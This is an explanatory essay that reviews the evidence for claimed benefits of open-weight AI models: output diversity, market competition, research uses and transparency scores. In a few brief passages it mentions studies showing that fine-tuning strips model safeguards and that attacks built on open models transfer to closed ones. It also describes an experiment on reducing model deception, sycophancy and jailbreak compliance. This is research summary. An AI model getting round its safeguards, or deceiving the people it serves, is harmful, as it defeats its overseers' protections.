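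Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look alike by this measure. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas to the same request, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that score two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after correcting for this. Neither team collected answers from people, so it is unclear whether models' answers are more alike than human writers' would be.

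In one example that is hard to dismiss, though, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor involving time. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined 2,150 of the answers, all from 43 open-weight models, and found that 90 per cent compared time to a river. When they gave a slightly different prompt to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 81 per cent of the answers did. The open models clearly did not produce much variety by default, although these figures aren't a fair comparison of open and closed models.

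Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. Anyone can do that with a closed model, so the simplest remedy may not require openness. Neither study compares products before and after companies customise them, which would directly test Kapoor and colleagues' suggestion. Their claim that openness "may" reduce sameness is still reasonable, but customisation has to work against models' strong tendency to resemble one another.

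### Market concentration

Whether open models increase competition depends on the layer of the market. The top layer is applications, the products people use, such as a customer service agent. Below them are the foundation models, and below those are the chips and data centres they run on.

The argument that open models distribute power is strongest for applications. A company that builds on a closed model depends on a supplier that may also be a competitor. OpenAI, for example, sells both ChatGPT and access to the models behind it. With an open model, the company can run the model on its own machines or choose among several hosts, which have to compete on price and speed because they all sell the same model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore expect open models to make it harder for a few model developers to dominate the markets built on their models.

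The obstacle at the model layer is the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2 cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 processors at the February 2024 rental price of $1.80 per hour. Anyone who starts from Llama 2's weights avoids this expense.

The estimate excludes salaries, data, the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful one, and the cost of serving the model afterwards. It also assumes that the processors are available. With 1,000 of them, 3.3 million hours is about four and a half months of continuous work. The barrier to entry is therefore much higher than $6 million, which strengthens the paper's point that few can afford to train such a model. Open weights let others avoid the expense, but someone still has to pay it for each new model.

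Developers who release open models can also attach conditions to their use. Llama 2's licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model to ask for separate permission, which Meta could refuse. A start-up that passed that limit later did not need permission. A second clause, which applied to companies of any size, forbade using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve other large language models. Meta thus encouraged competition among applications while protecting itself from competing model developers. Kimi K3's licence instead restricts large companies that host the model.

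Openness may also depend on model owners' long-term plans. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the owner. If they are right, competition from open models depends partly on strategies that the owners could change.

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker make the most fundamental objection in *Open (For Business)* (2023) and again in *Nature* in 2024. They argue that openness leaves power with the few companies that control the computing, data and other resources needed to build and deploy large models. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree, citing the 2023 paper when they concede that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among chip makers and computing providers. Open models may even bring these companies more business,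 since every host has to buy or rent processors.

The remaining disagreement is over the value of competition in the upper layers if the bottom layer stays the same. This competition can be very valuable to a software company choosing a supplier, but it does little for someone who wants to train a rival to the best models.

### Capability, prices and usage

Open models put pressure on closed ones only if they are good enough to replace them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of capabilities, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag in cyber capabilities was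 six to seven months in October 2026.

The true gap may be larger than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares them with private benchmarks, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from hosts that run open models badly. Even so, closed developers seem to lead open models by months rather than years.

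Open models did not win many customers in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models on OpenRouter cost six times as much as open ones on average, yet processed 80 per cent of the tokens and earned over 95 per cent of the revenue. Customers often chose a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks.

Nagle and Yue calculate that switching in those cases would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent and saved customers about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. They estimate that the value people already got from using open models instead of closed ones was $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion, so most of the economic benefit was hypothetical.

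The $24.8 billion estimate should be treated with some caution. OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market, and the calculation assumes that customers care only about price and benchmark scores. They may have had good reasons to pay more, such as the cost of switching, trust in a supplier or reluctance to use a Chinese model. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. On the other hand, the study doesn't count models that people run on their own machines, or the value of fine-tuning.

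Usage on OpenRouter has since reversed, with open-weight models at 69.1 per cent of tokens and closed models at 30.9 per cent, according to the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Closed models would nonetheless receive about 73 per cent of the revenue if they still cost six times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, and its figures over-represent models that lack an API elsewhere, according to Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) in *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

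Longpre and colleagues prefer to count downloads. Two of them, Shayne Longpre and Yacine Jernite, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Their records come from Hugging Face, where several of the team work, and cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. In their main comparisons, they count only downloads of models less than a year old, to exclude software that keeps fetching old models automatically.

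Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the United States for over 60 per cent. Then Stable Diffusion appeared, and thousands of people began to publish their own variants. Developers outside the top 20 went from 20 per cent of downloads to more than half. In the year to August 2025 the shares by origin were:

| Origin of the model's developer | Share of downloads |
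|---|---|
| Individuals without an affiliation | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% |
| China | 17.1% |
| United States | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 3.6% |

Concentration started to rise again in 2025, mainly because of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which together had 14 per cent of downloads. Three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models, for example by quantizing them, had over 22 per cent. Even when models released by individuals and online groups make up a large share of downloads, users may therefore still depend on a few companies that train the original models.

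These figures show that leadership among open models can change hands quickly, which is some evidence of competition. They can't show how much market power closed developers have lost, because they exclude closed models and because free downloads bring in no revenue. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, predicts an oligopoly of closed developers at the frontier alongside a larger open-model economy whose revenue is spread over many firms. If that happens, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about applications and mostly wrong about the most capable models.

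"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" conceded in 2024 that the size of the economic benefits was "largely undocumented". It said that many of the benefits depend on whether open models widen consumer choice and reduce costs, and might not appear if customers choose models mainly for their quality. It called on competition regulators to measure the benefits of foundation models and how openness affects them, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had begun to do. The studies of OpenRouter and Hugging Face have provided some of this evidence, but closed developers and cloud companies hold most usage data, which regulators are better placed than academics to obtain.

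## Claimed benefits for innovation, science and transparency

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open weights help people build new applications, speed up research and make AI more transparent. Weights alone are enough for some of this, but the rest requires training data, code or documentation, which developers of open models often don't release.

### Innovation

Organisations can adapt an open model to confidential data or to a language its developers neglected. The paper's example for languages is Typhoon, a Thai model from 2023.

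Adapting a model to a language can require continued pretraining, in which the model is trained on a large amount of new text and most or all of its weights are updated. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes teams that did this with GPT-2 for Spanish and with Llama 2 for Chinese. OpenAI's fine-tuning service would not have been enough, because it accepts at most 512 megabytes of data and does not update most of the weights.

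Some of their cases have measured results. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Another team merged a general open model with one specialised in biology, and after fine-tuning, the merged model came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical benchmarks. The closed models in both comparisons are long out of date. The medical result was also more a gain in privacy than in ability, since a hospital free to share its data could have got similar answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

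Openness helped produce these particular models, because their makers started from weights they could download and change. But nobody has measured how much innovation there would be without open models. A company that can't get an open model may build much the same product on a closed one.

Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to be at a disadvantage because their developers generally lack the conversation logs and user feedback that closed developers use to improve their models. This seems less true of the largest open developers now. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) classifies DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies with both a consumer app and their own API, so both can collect conversations from at least some of their users.

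The other disadvantage is that customisation splits users among many versions of a model, which weakens economies of scale. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that merging models might recover some of the loss. The medical model is a small success for merging, but merging can't supply missing user feedback.

### Research that needs weights

In an appendix, Kapoor and colleagues list 11 studies that used open models. Several clearly needed access to the weights. Wang and colleagues (2022) worked out which internal components of GPT-2 small identify the indirect object of a sentence. Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found a way to fine-tune a model with less memory, by storing its weights at low precision and training only a small set of added ones. Yang and colleagues (2023) showed that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Zou and colleagues (2023) used open models to construct attacks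 that also worked on closed ones, so openness can help people test closed models or bypass their safeguards.

The list shows that researchers use open models, but not how often they need to. Miller and colleagues looked into this more systematically. They took eight families of open models, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned them, and found 258 that needed access to weights. Many of those papers used a model in more than one way:

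| Use of the model | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Partly |
| Examining its internals | 27% | Partly |
| Compressing it | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | No |
| Combining it with other models | 8% | No |
| Testing it on different hardware | 1% | No |

Miller and colleagues also collected 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3. All of them involved prompting the model, which doesn't require access to its weights. They had to search specifically for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and they found eight.

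These figures show that many influential papers would have been impossible with the closed models on offer. In one of them, from 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2 to handle long texts with less memory and computing. Other researchers have cited that paper more than 2,000 times, and at least seven other papers in the sample used its method. The figures don't measure what share of AI research depends on open weights, because the team excluded papers that only prompted an open model.

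This is better evidence of cause than anything in the case for innovation, but the benefit came from access to weights, which researchers can have without a public release. Miller and colleagues note that closed developers could offer researchers far more control through their APIs but hold back to protect their intellectual property and revenue.

A recent experiment illustrates the difference. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, and experimented on five small open models from five developers. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

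For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved on the untrained model in a test they had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, since only they could revise their methods after seeing the results.

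The agents needed access to the weights because they were retraining the models, but the weights did not have to be public, so a company can do this research on its own closed models. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, whose weights only Anthropic had. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

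Chen and colleagues, a team based largely at Anthropic, could experiment on open models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta and Google without asking those companies for access. Other researchers can download the same models and test the team's methods. They may not be able to repeat the search that found those methods, because it depends on a closed model that Anthropic could retire.

### Retired models and repeatable experiments

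When a developer retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can check earlier findings about it. Kapoor and colleagues say closed developers regularly retire models. Even while a model is available, researchers may not know exactly what they are testing. Miller and colleagues describe a study of ChatGPT's mathematical ability in which researchers had to use the public web page. They had no official information about which version they were using and couldn't adjust how random its answers were.

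A closed model's safeguards can also hinder research. Park and colleagues (2022) wanted to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic comments, which most closed models would not generate.

Researchers can keep using an open-weight model after its developer retires it, because a downloaded file stays the same whatever the developer does. They still have to record which copy and settings they used. Perplexity's R1 1776, for example, answered questions at 16-bit precision that it refused at 8-bit, so two teams running it at different precisions could have reached opposite conclusions.

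### Research that also needs the training data

Suppose a model describes nurses as women more often than it should. Researchers can use the weights to measure this bias, but they have to compare the model with its training data to find out whether it copied the bias or amplified it.

Test contamination is a similar problem. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization instead of skill. Researchers can look for signs of this in a model's answers, but to check directly they need to search the training data for the questions. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and only IBM released its training code.

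Three of the 11 studies that Kapoor and colleagues list depended on more than a finished model's weights. The paper also cites these three as examples of research made possible by access to data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. One studied how filtering training data for "quality" affects a model's toxicity and performance.

Miller and colleagues studied eight model families, none of which had open pretraining data. They name BLOOM and OLMo as models that do. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Landay says that outsiders can't test, reproduce or challenge a company's work without the training data. Landay is right that outsiders need the data to reproduce a model, but the 258 papers show that they can do some testing without it.

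### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Kapoor and colleagues finally argue that access to weights lets outside researchers, auditors and journalists examine a model more deeply. This may reveal harms that developers miss, especially to groups with little representation among those developers. Microsoft (2026) made much the same case in a letter published in August, adding that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Microsoft has an interest here, since it publishes open models and rents out the computers that run them. But outsiders have made such discoveries. Open weights let them run R1 without DeepSeek's servers and establish that DeepSeek's censorship is in the weights.

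Kapoor and colleagues cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that open developers are also more transparent. The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions cover how a company built its main model (the data, labour and computing), the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers score each answer separately, and companies can contest the results.

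Kapoor and Bommasani helped create the index, and five of the eight people who wrote its 2025 edition also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The paper therefore cites its own authors' work as support. To their credit, the same people have since reported results that weaken their argument.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave three open developers an average of about 51 points and seven closed developers about 31. Questions about how the companies had built their models accounted for 14 points of this 20-point lead. Closed developers scored higher on several other subjects, including risks and usage policies.

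The lead shrank the next year, when Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the median open developer was only 5.5 points ahead of the median closed one. They had begun asking companies for reports instead of searching for public information, and some closed developers disclosed a lot. AI21 Labs, whose main model was closed at the time, gained 50 points.

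The December 2025 edition is the latest that Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, lists. It has stricter questions, 55 of them completely new, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones:

| Developer | Weights of main model | Main customers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | Businesses | 95 |
| Writer | Closed | Businesses | 72 |
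| AI21 Labs | Open | Businesses | 66 |
| Anthropic | Closed | Both | 46 |
| Google | Closed | Both | 41 |
| Amazon | Closed | Businesses | 39 |
| OpenAI | Closed | Both | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Open | Both | 32 |
| Meta | Open | Consumers | About 30 |
| Alibaba | Open | Both | 26 |
| Mistral | Closed | Both | About 18 |
| Midjourney | Closed | Consumers | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | Both | 14 |

Open developers still have the higher average, at about 50 points against 35, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scores 32, below the closed developers' median of 37. The three most influential open developers all score below the overall average of 41.

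### Does openness make developers more transparent?

The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into a product. This could explain IBM's and AI21 Labs' high scores even if openness had no effect, although Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

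The results for three companies that switched between open and closed main models from 2024 to 2025 fit the idea that openness goes with disclosure. IBM switched from a closed model to an open one, and its score rose. AI21 Labs also opened its main model and lost about 9 points, less than the average fall of 17. Mistral went from open to closed and lost 37 points, but it had also stopped submitting its own report, so the researchers had to rely on public information. The pattern did not hold for Writer, which stayed closed and improved, or for Meta, which stayed open and lost half its points.

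Releasing a model's weights directly makes some information public, because anyone who downloads the model can see its size and architecture. In the 2025 index, every open developer earned at least 75 per cent of the points for basic information about the model, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. One of the index's 100 questions is also whether the weights are open.

A model's weights don't show where the training data came from, what workers were paid or how much energy the training used. Yet questions about how companies built their models have contributed most to open developers' lead in transparency. Releasing weights can't have produced this information by itself. It's more likely that some companies value disclosure and so release both the weights and the information.

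IBM disclosed costs for its Granite 3 8B model that nobody could have worked out from the weights. The model cost about $10 million, of which the final pretraining run accounted for only $2 million. IBM spent another $4 million on processing data, $2 million on choosing training settings, and $2 million on later training and experiments.

Openness may even make it harder to learn how people use a model, since the developer can't monitor other people's copies. Anthropic, by contrast, has published findings from a million conversations with its closed models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta earned no points for disclosing usage data, though DeepSeek and Alibaba could have reported on their own services.

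Releasing weights also does not mean that the developer has tested the model adequately. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 to April 2026. They proposed four evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

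Their review didn't include closed models, so it can't show that open developers test less than closed ones. In the 2025 index, only four of the 13 companies evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. AI21 Labs and IBM are open developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI are closed. Outsiders can run some of the missing tests on an open model, but usually only after its release.
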